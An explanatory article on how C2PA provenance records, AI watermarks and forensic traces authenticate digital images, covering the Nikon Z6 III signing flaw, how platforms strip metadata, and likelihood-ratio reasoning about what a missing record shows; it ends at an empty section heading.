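# Removable provenance labels, watermarks and the forensic authentication of digital media

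## What are provenance records, watermarks and forensic traces meant to show?

Media authentication means finding out where an image, video or sound recording came from and what people or software have done to it since. Investigators, newsrooms and courts did this long before computers could generate convincing photographs, largely by asking whoever made the recording. Generative AI, which produces new pictures and sound on request, has made this harder because people can no longer tell much about a picture's authenticity from how it looks.

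Apart from witnesses, three kinds of evidence are used to authenticate digital media. A provenance record is a signed statement, attached to a file, describing how a device or program made and edited the file. A watermark is a signal in the pixels or sound that people cannot perceive but matching software can read. Forensic traces are marks that cameras, editing programs and AI generators unintentionally leave in a file, and examiners call the study of these traces passive forensics. Copying and sharing degrade all three kinds of evidence at different rates.

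### One photograph from camera to repost

Suppose a driver photographs a collision with an iPhone 18 Pro, which Apple announced in September 2026. The driver has switched on an optional mode, Apple Reference Image, in which the camera sensor signs its raw data before the data leave the sensor. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, compares the signed data to a film negative. The phone stores the data, and the driver can later have Apple's servers turn them into a viewable picture signed by Apple. The evidence is at its best at this point, because the phone holds a signed record of what the sensor captured and the ordinary photo contains faint traces of the sensor that took it. The photo has no watermark because no AI tool has been used on it.

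Before posting the photo, the driver erases a passer-by with Clean Up, an AI editing tool in Apple's Photos app. Starting with version 27.2 of its operating systems, Apple adds an invisible watermark, Google DeepMind's SynthID, to pictures processed with Clean Up and several other tools. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *肉眼不可见* (2026) that this happens even when the user really took the photograph. The passer-by remains visible in the Reference Image. The edited copy still shows a real collision, but it now contains a mark that people associate with AI.

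The driver uploads the edited copy to a social network, which resizes and recompresses it. Any signed record attached to the copy may well be lost. The watermark will probably last, and the sensor's traces grow fainter. A stranger then takes a screenshot, which creates a new file on the stranger's phone. Its metadata (the data about a file stored alongside its content) describe the screenshot, not the collision. The stranger posts it with a new caption, and another platform compresses it again. Someone who checks this last copy finds no signed record, perhaps a watermark, and whatever other traces survived two rounds of compression. The photograph is real, but the one clear signal left in it points to AI. Anyone who wants to deny the collision can use that signal to dismiss the photograph. Lawyers and researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by dismissing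 a genuine recording as fake because everyone knows that fakes are easy to make.

If the picture had started in ChatGPT, it would have had more labels at first. OpenAI attaches a signed record to the images its tools generate and also embeds SynthID in them, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The same upload and screenshot would remove the record but probably not the watermark. The invented collision and the real one can therefore be in the same condition by the time of the repost, and a detector that reports only whether a watermark is present will give the same answer for both. The Reference Image on the driver's phone would distinguish them, if somebody thought to ask for it.

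### What each kind of evidence consists of

The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body, and apps show users these records as Content Credentials. A C2PA record can list the camera or AI model that produced a file, the edits that followed and the organisation that signed the list. If anyone alters the list afterwards, the signature fails verification. Older kinds of metadata, such as the Exif fields in which cameras store date and exposure, lack this protection, and anyone can rewrite them with free software. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that a valid record is "not proof that the content is true". It ties a set of claims to a signer, so it is of little use to a reader who has no reason to trust that signer.

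A watermark is embedded in the content itself. An encoder program changes the pixels or sound very slightly, and a decoder program checks for the change. Because the mark is part of the picture, it can survive a screenshot, which discards the metadata. But a watermark holds far less information than metadata can. It may convey only its own presence, or it may contain an identifying number that leads to a fuller record stored elsewhere. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google has watermarked more than ten billion images and video frames.

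Forensic traces do not depend on the cooperation of whoever made the file. Each camera sensor leaves a fixed pattern of small pixel differences in its pictures, known as the sensor noise pattern or PRNU. Each round of compression also leaves its own regularities, and AI generators tend to leave statistical patterns in what they produce. Examiners look for these traces by hand or with a detector, software that scores how likely a file is to be synthetic. Many files have no watermark or signed record, so these traces are all that examiners can look for. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI image generators in which only 38% had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. Photographs from older cameras also lack signed records.

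Young and colleagues also discuss fingerprinting, in which a service computes a short code from a file's content and searches a database for similar codes. A match shows that the file resembles one already stored. That can lead an examiner to an earlier and better copy, but it does not show where that copy came from.

### "Made by AI" and "a genuine recording"

People who ask whether a suspicious picture is real or fake are asking about two separate claims. One is that an AI system made the file. The other is that the file is a genuine recording, meaning that a camera or microphone captured the event it appears to show. Evidence for one claim is often useless for the other, and failing to establish either claim does not show that it is false.

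Apple's Reference Image is meant to confirm what the sensor captured, while metadata and SynthID, according to Apple (2026), help users identify images that AI generated or edited. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar distinction by using the term "content authentication" only for the use of provenance methods to show that non-synthetic content is authentic.

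| Finding | Bearing on "made by AI" | Bearing on "a genuine recording" |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record signed by an AI company | Strong | Strong evidence against |
| Valid record signed by a camera | Evidence against | Strong as to what reached the sensor |
| AI watermark present | Strong that an AI tool made or edited the file | Weak, since edited photographs can have one too |
| Sensor noise that matches a known camera | Evidence against | Supports it, and points to one device |
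| High score from a detector of synthetic media | Depends on the detector's error rates | Depends on the same rates |
| No record and no watermark | Very little | Very little |

The bottom row causes the most trouble in practice. When OpenAI's public checking tool finds neither a record nor a watermark, the result is inconclusive, because someone may have removed them. OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for software developers, states that the check does not cover other companies' models. Google Messages, which began to display Content Credentials in 2026, shows a file's history only when one is available. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, points out that users cannot tell from the feature whether a picture is real.

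The description "made by AI" is too coarse. The driver's photo is a camera picture with one repainted patch, and Young and colleagues expect most media to become similar mixtures. For such a file, the useful question is which part the AI tool changed and whether that part matters to the dispute. Erasing a passer-by may be harmless in a dispute over a dented door, but it may be decisive if the passer-by was a witness.

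A genuine recording can also mislead. If someone photographs a screen that displays a fake, the sensor still records real light. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for this trick. A real photograph of one collision can also circulate as a photograph of another, and signatures, watermarks and noise patterns do not protect against a false caption.

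Gowal and colleagues separate detecting AI content from establishing its provenance because even a detector that never made a mistake would not identify which model produced a picture, or for whom. An investigator trying to find the person behind a fake needs that information far more than confirmation that the picture is AI-generated.

### Laundering

Laundering is any handling, innocent or deliberate, that removes or weakens the evidence of a file's origin. Most of it is innocent, as when platforms recompress uploads to save bandwidth, messaging apps shrink pictures, or people take screenshots to share things quickly. To imitate this, Nemecek and colleagues reduced images to 75% of their size, saved them as JPEG files at quality 70, which discards fine detail, and enlarged them again.

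Deliberate removal can go much further. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) ranks adversaries in levels. One level, which the paper calls "adversarial laundering", consists of JPEG compression at quality 75, format conversion, a crop of 10% from each side, colour correction and audio resampling, though people do all of these things to files every day with nothing to hide. At a higher level, the adversary passes the file through another company's generative model, which outputs a near-identical copy (regeneration), or runs a published attack designed to destroy watermarks.

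That overlap limits what an examiner can infer from damage alone. A file sent through a family group chat and a file compressed to hide its source may look alike, so a missing record is poor evidence of bad intent. The difference between everyday and deliberate damage matters more to the people who design watermarks. Gowal and colleagues use "robustness" for survival under everyday changes and "security" for resistance to an attacker. They regard perfect security as impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues expect that the most capable attackers, such as states, can defeat records, watermarks and fingerprints alike.

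A forger can also add misleading evidence, for example by copying an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph to discredit it. Laundering removes evidence and leaves an examiner with too little to judge the file. Forgery is worse in one respect, because the examiner may not notice that anything is wrong.

### How much a finding is worth

Detectors can miss synthetic files or wrongly flag genuine ones. The true positive rate is the share of synthetic (or marked) files that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine (or unmarked) files that it flags. A detector that flags files more readily catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files, so engineers fix the false positive rate at a low value and then measure the true positive rate. For instance, Gowal and colleagues set every watermark detector they compared to a false positive rate of 0.1%.

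Neither rate is the number that a judge or a newspaper editor wants, which is the probability that this particular file is synthetic. To get there one needs the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the finding is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is true. For a flag from a detector, that is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. With rates of 99% and 1%, the figures that Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva use, the ratio is 99. The rule for using it is a form of Bayes' theorem:

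**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are the odds that the file is synthetic, judged on everything known before the test. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are synthetic, the detector flags 99 of them and also 99 of the 9,900 genuine ones, so a flagged picture is as likely to be genuine as synthetic. The flag multiplies the prior odds of 1 to 99 by 99, giving odds of 1 to 1. If half of the pictures had been synthetic, the same flag would have given odds of 99 to 1. A detector with "99% accuracy" can therefore leave the question undecided or nearly settle it, depending on the other evidence.

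Laundering a file can weaken the evidence from a failure to find a watermark far more than the evidence from a match. Suppose that recompression and regeneration cut a watermark detector's true positive rate from 99% to 50% while its false positive rate stays at 1%. The likelihood ratio for a match falls from 99 to 50, which is still strong. A failure to find the watermark favoured "unmarked" by a factor of 99 before laundering (99% against 1%), but only by a factor of about 2 afterwards (99% against 50%).

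A likelihood ratio compares two particular hypotheses, and its value depends on both. Suppose a watermark detector never errs, and 5% of genuine photographs have been edited with an AI tool like Clean Up. A match then proves that an AI tool handled the file. But the likelihood ratio for AI having generated the whole scene, rather than a camera having recorded it, is at most 20, because 5% of genuine photographs would also produce a match.

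An examiner still has to ask how probable a valid signed record would be if the picture were false, even though the signature itself either checks out or does not. The answer depends on the chances of stolen keys, careless or dishonest signers, and photographs of screens. Those probabilities are much harder to measure in a laboratory than a detector's error rate.

In a US federal court, the party offering a recording must first produce enough evidence to support a finding that the recording is what that party claims it is. The judge or jury then decides how much to believe it. Courts did not design these rules around numbers such as detector scores. Would a valid signature, a watermark match, an examiner's reading of sensor noise or a detector's score of 99% persuade a judge or jury?

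## What does a valid provenance record prove?

A valid signature is the easiest of these findings to check and probably the easiest to read too much into. C2PA calls a signed record a manifest, and one file can contain several. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification, from January 2026, defines the parts of a manifest. Version 2.4 had become the reference version by July, according to IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body.

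### How a camera and an editor build a record

Suppose a press photographer photographs the collision with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera's software writes assertions, which are labelled statements about the file. One may give the camera model and lens, and another may list actions such as creating the file. The software sorts these assertions into two lists. The signer answers for everything in the "created" list but not for the "gathered" list, which holds material from elsewhere, such as a caption that a person typed. This can matter in a dispute over where the photographer stood, because the signer answers for a GPS position in the manifest's "created" list but not for one in the ordinary Exif metadata.

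One assertion must be a hard binding, which ties the manifest to the file. The software computes a hash of the file's bytes, except those the manifest occupies. If anyone changes a bit that the hash covers, the hash no longer matches. The software may also leave out other parts of the file, but a validator (the software that checks manifests) reports this. A manifest can also contain soft bindings, such as a fingerprint or a watermark identifier, which help people find a stored copy of a file's lost manifest. C2PA forbids their use as hard bindings.

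The software then writes the claim, a list containing the hash of every assertion and the name of the signing tool, and signs it with a private key. With H for the hash function, the chain looks like this:

**claim = H(assertion 1), H(assertion 2), …, H(assertion n), name of the tool**

**signature = Sign(private key, claim)**

**time stamp = Sign(time-stamping authority's key, H(signature), time)**

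A forger who alters a pixel breaks the hard binding. If the forger updates the binding to match the altered image, the binding's hash no longer matches the one in the claim, and updating the claim invalidates the signature. The forger can still delete the manifest and sign a new one with another key, so a reader has to check who signed it.

The signature comes with a certificate, in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular signer. That authority may hold a certificate from a higher one, and the chain ends at a trust anchor, an authority that the validator accepts without further proof. C2PA publishes a trust list of these anchors. Anyone can make their own certificate, and a signature that uses it will pass every mathematical test, so a validator can tell it from a camera maker's signature only by checking the trust list.

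A time-stamping authority, which has its own trust list, can countersign the signature to show that it existed by a certain time. Without a time stamp, a manifest stops being valid once its certificate expires or the issuer revokes it. Version 2.3 recommends time stamps where possible, although IPTC says recent versions require them. The signing tool can also enter a time, but no outside authority vouches for it. Even a trusted time stamp gives only the latest time at which the signature could have been made, and the photograph may be much older.

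When the newspaper crops the picture, the editing program writes a new manifest, called the active manifest, which comes last. It lists the original as an "ingredient" and copies the camera's manifest into the cropped file. The editing program must validate the original when importing it and record the results. Later validators can check the camera's signature again, but they cannot compare the camera's hash with the original picture, because the cropped file does not contain it. Unless the newspaper can produce the original, a reader therefore relies on the editing program to have linked the two pictures correctly.

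### What a validator checks

A validator finds the active manifest, tests its structure, recomputes the hashes, and checks the signature, certificate, time stamp and ingredients. Under C2PA, a manifest can be well-formed, valid or trusted, and each state requires the one before it. The file itself gets a separate result.

| Result | What the validator found | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest has the required parts in the required form | Nothing yet about who signed it |
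| Valid | The signature matches the claim, the certificate was in date, and the validator knows of no revocation | Someone with the key signed these assertions, and nobody has altered them |
| Trusted | The certificate leads to an anchor on the validator's list | An accepted authority vouches for the signer |
| Valid asset | The hard binding matches, and the manifest is valid or trusted | The bytes that the hash covers are unchanged since signing |
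| Hash mismatch | The file does not fit the hard binding | Someone changed the file, or the manifest belongs to another file |
| Untrusted signer | The certificate leads to no accepted anchor | The signature may be sound, but the signer could be anyone |
| Revocation check skipped | The validator did not ask the issuer about the certificate | The issuer may have revoked it |
| Ingredient of unknown provenance | An earlier version has no manifest | The signed history starts partway through |

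A mismatch is weak evidence of deceit, since a website's recompression causes one too.

The strongest validation result, a trusted manifest on a valid asset, shows that a signer with an accepted certificate attested to the manifest's assertions about the file's bytes, and that those bytes have not changed since. It does not show that the assertions are true, and C2PA (2025) disclaims any "value judgments" on that point in its FAQ. C2PA also allows gaps in a file's history. If someone modifies a file without updating its record, a later signer can attach a new manifest, and readers can then rely on that signer.

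The signer is usually a product. According to C2PA's security guidance, signers have not been people or organisations since version 2.0 of the specification. The signature on the cropped photograph belongs to the editing program, and it would look the same if a propagandist had used that program. The newspaper can add its name through an identity assertion, a format from the separate Creator Assertions Working Group, and sign it with a second certificate. IPTC keeps a list of verified news publishers for this purpose. Under its certificate policy (IPTC, 2026), IPTC verifies information about the publisher, a certification authority issues the certificate, and IPTC adds it to the list. Being on the list shows that an organisation publishes news, but IPTC does not judge the quality or truth of what it publishes.

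To conclude from a valid record that the collision happened, we must also assume that the key stayed inside the genuine product, that the product described its own actions correctly, and that the light reaching the sensor came from a real crash. Cryptography guarantees none of these. There is also a legal question of whether such a record can authenticate itself in court.

### The Nikon Z6 III

The second assumption failed in 2025 with the Nikon Z6 III. Nikon had added its Authenticity Service to the camera in a firmware update, mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Adam Horshack, a photographer who writes on camera forums, found that the camera would sign a picture it had not taken.

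PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes how Horshack got a Z6 III to sign an image taken with another camera. Horshack saved a raw image with the first camera and moved the memory card to a Z6 III with C2PA switched on. The Z6 III's multiple-exposure mode can merge a raw file from the card with a new shot, so Horshack used the saved image as the first frame and took the second with the lens cap on. The "Light" overlay setting favours the brighter frame, so the black shot added nothing. The camera signed the merged image, which passed the online checking tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a community founded by Adobe that promotes C2PA and builds software for it.

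Nikon suspended the service in early September, and Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduced its notice. The suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Horshack then generated a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, encoded it in Nikon's raw format, inserted it into the structure of a real raw file and repeated the trick. The first signed image had been a photograph of a screen, but this time the Z6 III signed an exact digital copy of an AI image.

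Horshack got the picture signed without stealing a key or breaking any encryption. The camera's firmware signed it as if the camera had taken it, although C2PA's format would have allowed the firmware to list the imported frame as an ingredient of unknown provenance.

Nikon responded by revoking every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged images. C2PA's specification lets validators skip the online revocation check, because a query can reveal to an observer which file someone is examining. Two sites that both follow the specification can therefore reach different results on the same forged photograph.

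The case gives an examiner a lower bound on the probability that a false picture has a valid record. If a Z6 III picture was signed with one of those certificates, the signature is little evidence that the picture is genuine unless other evidence rules out the multiple-exposure trick. Revoking the certificates also hurts honest photographers, because genuine pictures they signed without a time stamp lose their validity along with the forgeries.

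### Records that contradict the watermark

The Z6 III's record contained a false statement. A record can also mislead by omission. In a March 2026 paper, Nemecek and colleagues test what happens when an AI image has a provenance record that doesn't mention AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated.

The team generated 500 images with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, with its built-in watermark turned off. They embedded Pixel Seal, a watermark from Meta with a 256-bit message, and counted it as present when the decoder recovered more than 75% of the bits. Guessing would recover about half. They made one set with no watermark or record, one with only the watermark, and two with both, one with an honest record and the other with a misleading one. The honest record listed Stable Diffusion XL as the image's creator and identified the source as AI. The misleading record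 listed only an edit in "PhotoEditor/2.0" and gave no source type. Three further sets received the misleading record after JPEG compression at quality 80, a 10% crop with resizing, or the simulated screenshot, for a total of 3,500 test images.

All the signed images had cryptographically valid manifests. The decoder recovered 99.9% of the watermark's bits on average from the undamaged images and never less than 90% from the damaged ones. The team submitted one image to the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking tool, which did not check for the watermark. The tool displayed the image as AI-generated when it carried the accurate record and as human-edited when it carried the misleading one.

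Nemecek and colleagues propose that validators read both signals and compare them:

| Valid record | AI watermark | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Silent zone |
| No | Yes | Fragile provenance |
| Yes | No | Authenticated content |
| Yes, and it declares AI generation | Yes | Verified synthetic |
| Yes, without that declaration | Yes | Authenticated fake |

This check sorted all 3,500 images correctly, including the 2,000 with misleading records. The perfect score depended heavily on the set-up, because the team controlled both the signing and the detection and used a single, very robust watermark. If the watermark fades below the threshold, the check classifies a misleading file as authenticated content.

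The paper overstates how easily such a file would pass as trusted. The team signed with a certificate it had made itself, and the checking tool warned that the issuer was unrecognised. They argue that a certificate from an approved editing program would remove the warning, which is plausible, but they did not try one. They also say the specification permits the missing source type, but C2PA's rules are stricter than that. Version 2.3 requires a standard manifest to include either a "created" or an "opened" action, and the misleading record, as the paper describes it, has neither. C2PA's implementation guidance also calls for a declared source type for newly created content.

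A patient forger could meet these rules. An approved editing program that opens an AI image with no record can list "opened" and "edited" in the manifest, with the original as an ingredient of unknown provenance. Every statement in that manifest would be true, but a careless reader would still take the picture for a human's work. The validator's results include the warning in a row that few people would read.

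The label "authenticated fake" is also too strong for a real file. Nemecek and colleagues used no camera photographs. If someone copied an AI watermark onto a genuine photograph with a valid camera record, the check would label the photograph a fake. A contradiction between the two signals is a good reason to look for the original file, but the signals alone cannot show which of them is misleading.

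### Stolen keys and the trust list

A thief who copies a signing key can sign as its owner until someone notices. C2PA first tries to make the key hard to copy. To get a certificate, a product must pass an evaluation and may have to supply evidence from its own hardware, according to C2PA. The conformance programme runs these evaluations. It began with two security levels, and Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher one, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. The Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate* advises developers who hold keys themselves to use the highest level of security and warns against sending keys by email.

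The second answer is revocation combined with time stamps. Suppose a thief copies a key on Monday and the issuer revokes its certificate on Friday. Pictures that the owner signed and time-stamped the week before remain valid, and the thief cannot obtain a trusted time stamp for a past date. After Friday, a validator that checks for revocation will reject any forgery without a time stamp. But a forgery that the thief signed and time-stamped on Wednesday still passes, because the validator checks whether the issuer had revoked the certificate by the time of signing. C2PA accepts this weakness so that old records remain valid after their certificates expire or are revoked. An examiner who learns of a theft should disregard the validator's result for anything signed with the key between the theft and the revocation.

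Until the end of 2025, developers could get onto the list that validators used fairly easily, by buying a certificate from any certification authority and asking for a place on an interim trust list. C2PA froze that list on 1 January 2026, and new certificates now go to products that have passed the conformance programme. C2PA promises that content signed while an interim certificate was in date will always count as valid under the older trust model, and the checking tool adds a disclaimer to such files. An examiner therefore needs to know which list a "trusted" result relied on.

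It is less clear how much approval under the new programme proves. Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, reports that applicants in the first phase declared their own compliance with the requirements, because auditing was complicated and the organisers wanted to start quickly. C2PA describes the approved products as vetted by its administering authority. That vetting would have caught the Z6 III's flaw only if it covered unusual camera modes, which a self-declaration is unlikely to do.

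The trust list also gives a consortium of large companies, with Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on its steering committee, a say in whose signatures count. As a way around this, the specification says validators should let users add their own trust anchors and may let them keep a private "address book" of signers they know. A newsroom could use the address book to accept a freelancer's homemade certificate, but a member of the public who checked the freelancer's picture on a website would still see an untrusted signer.

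### Identity and privacy

A record that contains a name, a location and an exact time can endanger a witness who films police violence. C2PA replies that the format does not require a name. The signer is a tool, and any identity assertion can use a pseudonym or be anonymous. C2PA's *Content Credentials* also urges toolmakers to give creators control over the provenance data in a record.

The specification lets a later program redact data already in a record. The program can remove an assertion, such as the camera's location data, from an ingredient's manifest, but it must leave a note of which assertion it removed. It cannot remove the list of actions or the hard binding. The camera's signature remains valid because the claim contains only the hash of the missing assertion. Readers can see that an assertion is missing and roughly what type of information it held.

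IPTC warns that many tools do not yet support redaction well. Its interim advice to publishers is "clean slate stamping", which means stripping every earlier manifest at publication and signing a new one that contains only what the publisher is willing to attest. This protects the source but removes the signed history, including the camera's signature, so readers have only the publisher's word. If a court later needs the camera's record, it will have to come from the newsroom's own copy, which could expose the source.

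IPTC quotes Paul Reinitz, a consultant formerly at Getty Images, as saying, "You can't have both complete anonymity and verified authenticity." Reinitz suggests that creators prove their identity privately to a news organisation, which then signs the content publicly. That works for people whom a newsroom knows and trusts. IPTC also hopes that the absence of C2PA data will one day be enough to suggest that content might not be trustworthy. If audiences come to think that way, they will suspect witnesses who have good reason to leave off a record of hiding something, even though records will remain optional.

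## Why do provenance records disappear when a file is shared?

A missing provenance record can be a reason for suspicion only if genuine files normally keep theirs, and very few do. An image file holds compressed picture data and a header with information about the picture. The record, called a manifest, is easy to lose because it usually sits in the header with the older Exif fields, and a phone or browser can display the picture without it.

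### How the record gets lost

A screenshot drops the record because it copies only what the screen displays. Free metadata software can also delete the record by rewriting the header, without changing any pixels. Ordinary uploading probably destroys far more records than either. When the driver posts the collision photograph, the platform decodes the file into pixels, scales the image to several sizes and compresses each one into a new file. The new files include the old metadata only if an engineer has set the software to copy it.

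This loss can be accidental. IPTC (2016) tested 15 social media sites and found that ten removed at least some metadata from images downloaded to a computer. In some cases the metadata disappeared only if the site had rescaled the image. Michael Steidl, then IPTC's managing director, suggested that the sites' quality staff might not know about the loss.

Copying the old header into the new file would preserve a caption or a photographer's credit, but it would not keep a C2PA record valid, because the resized copy would no longer match the record's hard binding. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026), part of a regular survey of images on news sites, lists a case from July 2026 in which the signature verified but the image had changed after signing. A platform that wants to keep the history must sign a new manifest for the new file, as the newspaper's editing program did. World Privacy Forum's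 *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* describes how a large content delivery network (a company that stores and serves images for other websites) does roughly this whenever it resizes a customer's picture. Signing new manifests is therefore possible at scale, but it takes engineering work and a signing certificate.

### Why platforms and publishers strip metadata

One reason is that smaller files load faster. In Sourcefabric's interview *Why photo metadata matters*, an IPTC representative recalls publishers trying to strip their websites down to as few bytes as possible. According to OpenAI figures reported by The Decoder, in 2024 C2PA data made a PNG image from OpenAI's developer interface about 3% larger and a WebP image from ChatGPT 32% larger. The manifest does not shrink in proportion to the image, so it adds the largest percentage to the small versions that fill social media feeds.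 IPTC accepts that publishers may want to strip metadata from these.

Privacy is a better reason to strip metadata. Metadata can contain the photographer's name, phone number and exact location, and many people who upload photographs do not know this. Melcher System's *Who kills our metadata* reports that The New York Times defended stripping as a way to protect the journalist's confidentiality. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) retells a scenario from the human rights organisation WITNESS. A documentary filmmaker uses C2PA-enabled software because her distributors require it, and gives her name, email address and country during setup. She then captures evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to send it to reporters anonymously. A platform that discards all metadata protects her without having to identify which fields are dangerous.

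Neither reason requires a company to remove everything. C2PA lets a program redact a location and keep the rest. Some publishers have also changed how they handle older kinds of metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) compares the share of images with credit information on named news sites in 2019 and 2026. The share rose from 0% to 95% at USA Today and fell from 31% to 0% at The Washington Post, where IPTC found no embedded metadata in the images it sampled.

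### What tests of platforms and news sites found

In October 2025, for The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its C2PA record named Sora and OpenAI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings, and all eight removed the record. Only YouTube told viewers anything, in a description that they had to click to open, and its wording, "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI. One clip is too few to estimate a rate, but the result leaves little doubt that platforms normally removed these records at the time.

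Later tests mostly measured whether platforms displayed an AI label rather than whether they kept the provenance record. A platform can read the record on arrival, show a label and still discard the record. In March 2026, a reporter for Indicator, a publication on digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them to five platforms for the article *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) generated 17 photorealistic files with ten AI tools, posted them to four platforms on 21 September and looked for labels 24 hours later.

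| Platform | Labelled, Indicator, March 2026 | Labelled, Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The two columns cover different tools and very different numbers of files, which may partly explain the apparent jump on Instagram. Even so, labelling has probably improved. In its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator found labels on only 169 of 516 posts.

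Many failures happened because companies did not read each other's marks. IPTC (2026) inferred from Indicator's results that Instagram seemed to read an older IPTC metadata field and ignore C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Meta's generator wrote only the older field, so LinkedIn missed Meta's images. Pinterest read both kinds but could not interpret the more complex C2PA records that Google used. Results also changed between tests. In March YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

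Rijsbosch and colleagues also downloaded their posts where the platforms allowed it. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could still read, presumably the SynthID watermarks in the pixels. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, as C2PA data. Downloads from other platforms generally didn't include the label, so someone who saved a video and posted it on another site would pass on neither the provenance record nor the AI label.

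Those uploads came from cooperative users who left every mark in place. To study other people's posts, the team searched the same four platforms for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and three members examined a sample of the results by eye. They identified 43 posts as deepfakes, meaning AI- or computer-generated scenes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. The team counted a post as synthetic only when it showed clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes, and the true share with labels may be lower.

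Few lead photographs on major news sites carry provenance records, although publishers have the most to gain from proving where their pictures came from. Each month IPTC's crawler visits a list of major publishers and examines the lead photograph in up to 20 recent articles from each. In July 2026 it found a C2PA manifest in 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), and four of the 15 were on IPTC's own website. By November, according to IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026), the figure had risen to 0.54% of 7,350 images from 477 publishers, or about 40 pictures.

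IPTC warns that it cannot easily tell whether a record was stripped or never existed. Most cameras still do not sign their pictures, so many files without a record must never have had one. But stripping is clearly routine too. In September, 89.3% of the sampled images had no embedded metadata. Cameras normally write Exif data, so a photograph with none has almost certainly passed through software that removed it.

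### What a missing record tells an observer

The likelihood ratio for a missing record compares how often AI images lack one with how often genuine photographs do. If every AI image has lost its record by the time somebody sees it, and 99.78% of genuine photographs have none either, then:

**likelihood ratio = P(no record | AI) ÷ P(no record | genuine) = 1 ÷ 0.9978 ≈ 1.002**

An observer who thought a picture equally likely to be AI-generated or genuine would move from 50% to just under 50.1%, which is almost no evidence either way.

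Both inputs are rough. IPTC's figure covers lead images on news sites rather than ordinary photographs, and some of those images are synthetic. Six of the 15 manifests found in July were signed by OpenAI, so the share of genuine photographs with a record must have been lower than 0.22%. With November's 0.54%, the ratio is 1.005. If one AI image in ten kept its record, the ratio would fall to about 0.9, and a missing record would be very slight evidence that a photograph is genuine. All of these ratios are too close to 1 for a missing record to change anyone's judgement of an image.

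AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that as cameras and microphones come to sign what they capture, fabricated material without a record will attract more scrutiny. For the prediction to be right, the records also have to survive sharing. Suppose that 80% of genuine photographs had a signed record when taken but only 5% of those records survived an upload. Only 4% of the genuine photographs in circulation would then have a record, and the likelihood ratio for a missing one would be only 1.04. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the standard, argues that the standard's advocates have sometimes overstated what it delivers. Telling the public to distrust unsigned pictures would be such an overstatement while platforms continue to delete the signatures.

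A missing record can be strong evidence about a file whose handling is known. Suppose the press photographer hands over a memory card and says that the picture on it came straight from a camera with signing switched on, and that 95% of such files have an intact manifest. A missing manifest is then 20 times more probable if the photographer's account is wrong (100%) than if it is right (5%). But the account may be wrong for a harmless reason, such as the photographer having exported the picture from an editing program and forgotten. The missing manifest therefore counts much more against the claim that this is the native file than against the collision having happened.

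The same caution applies to a file that somebody suspects came from ChatGPT. OpenAI says its checker may find nothing even if nobody has removed any marks, because the file is older than the marking system or comes from a product that does not add marks.

A missing platform label is slight evidence that a post is genuine, because platforms now label a substantial share of AI posts and very few genuine ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of deepfakes on sensitive topics. If practically no genuine videos have one, a genuine video is about 1.5 times as likely as such a deepfake to be unlabelled (100% against 67%). The evidence is even weaker if someone took care to remove a fake's marks. Viewers may find a missing label more reassuring than they should. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite experiments in which labels on some AI content increased people's belief in misleading AI content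 without labels.

### Finding a lost record again

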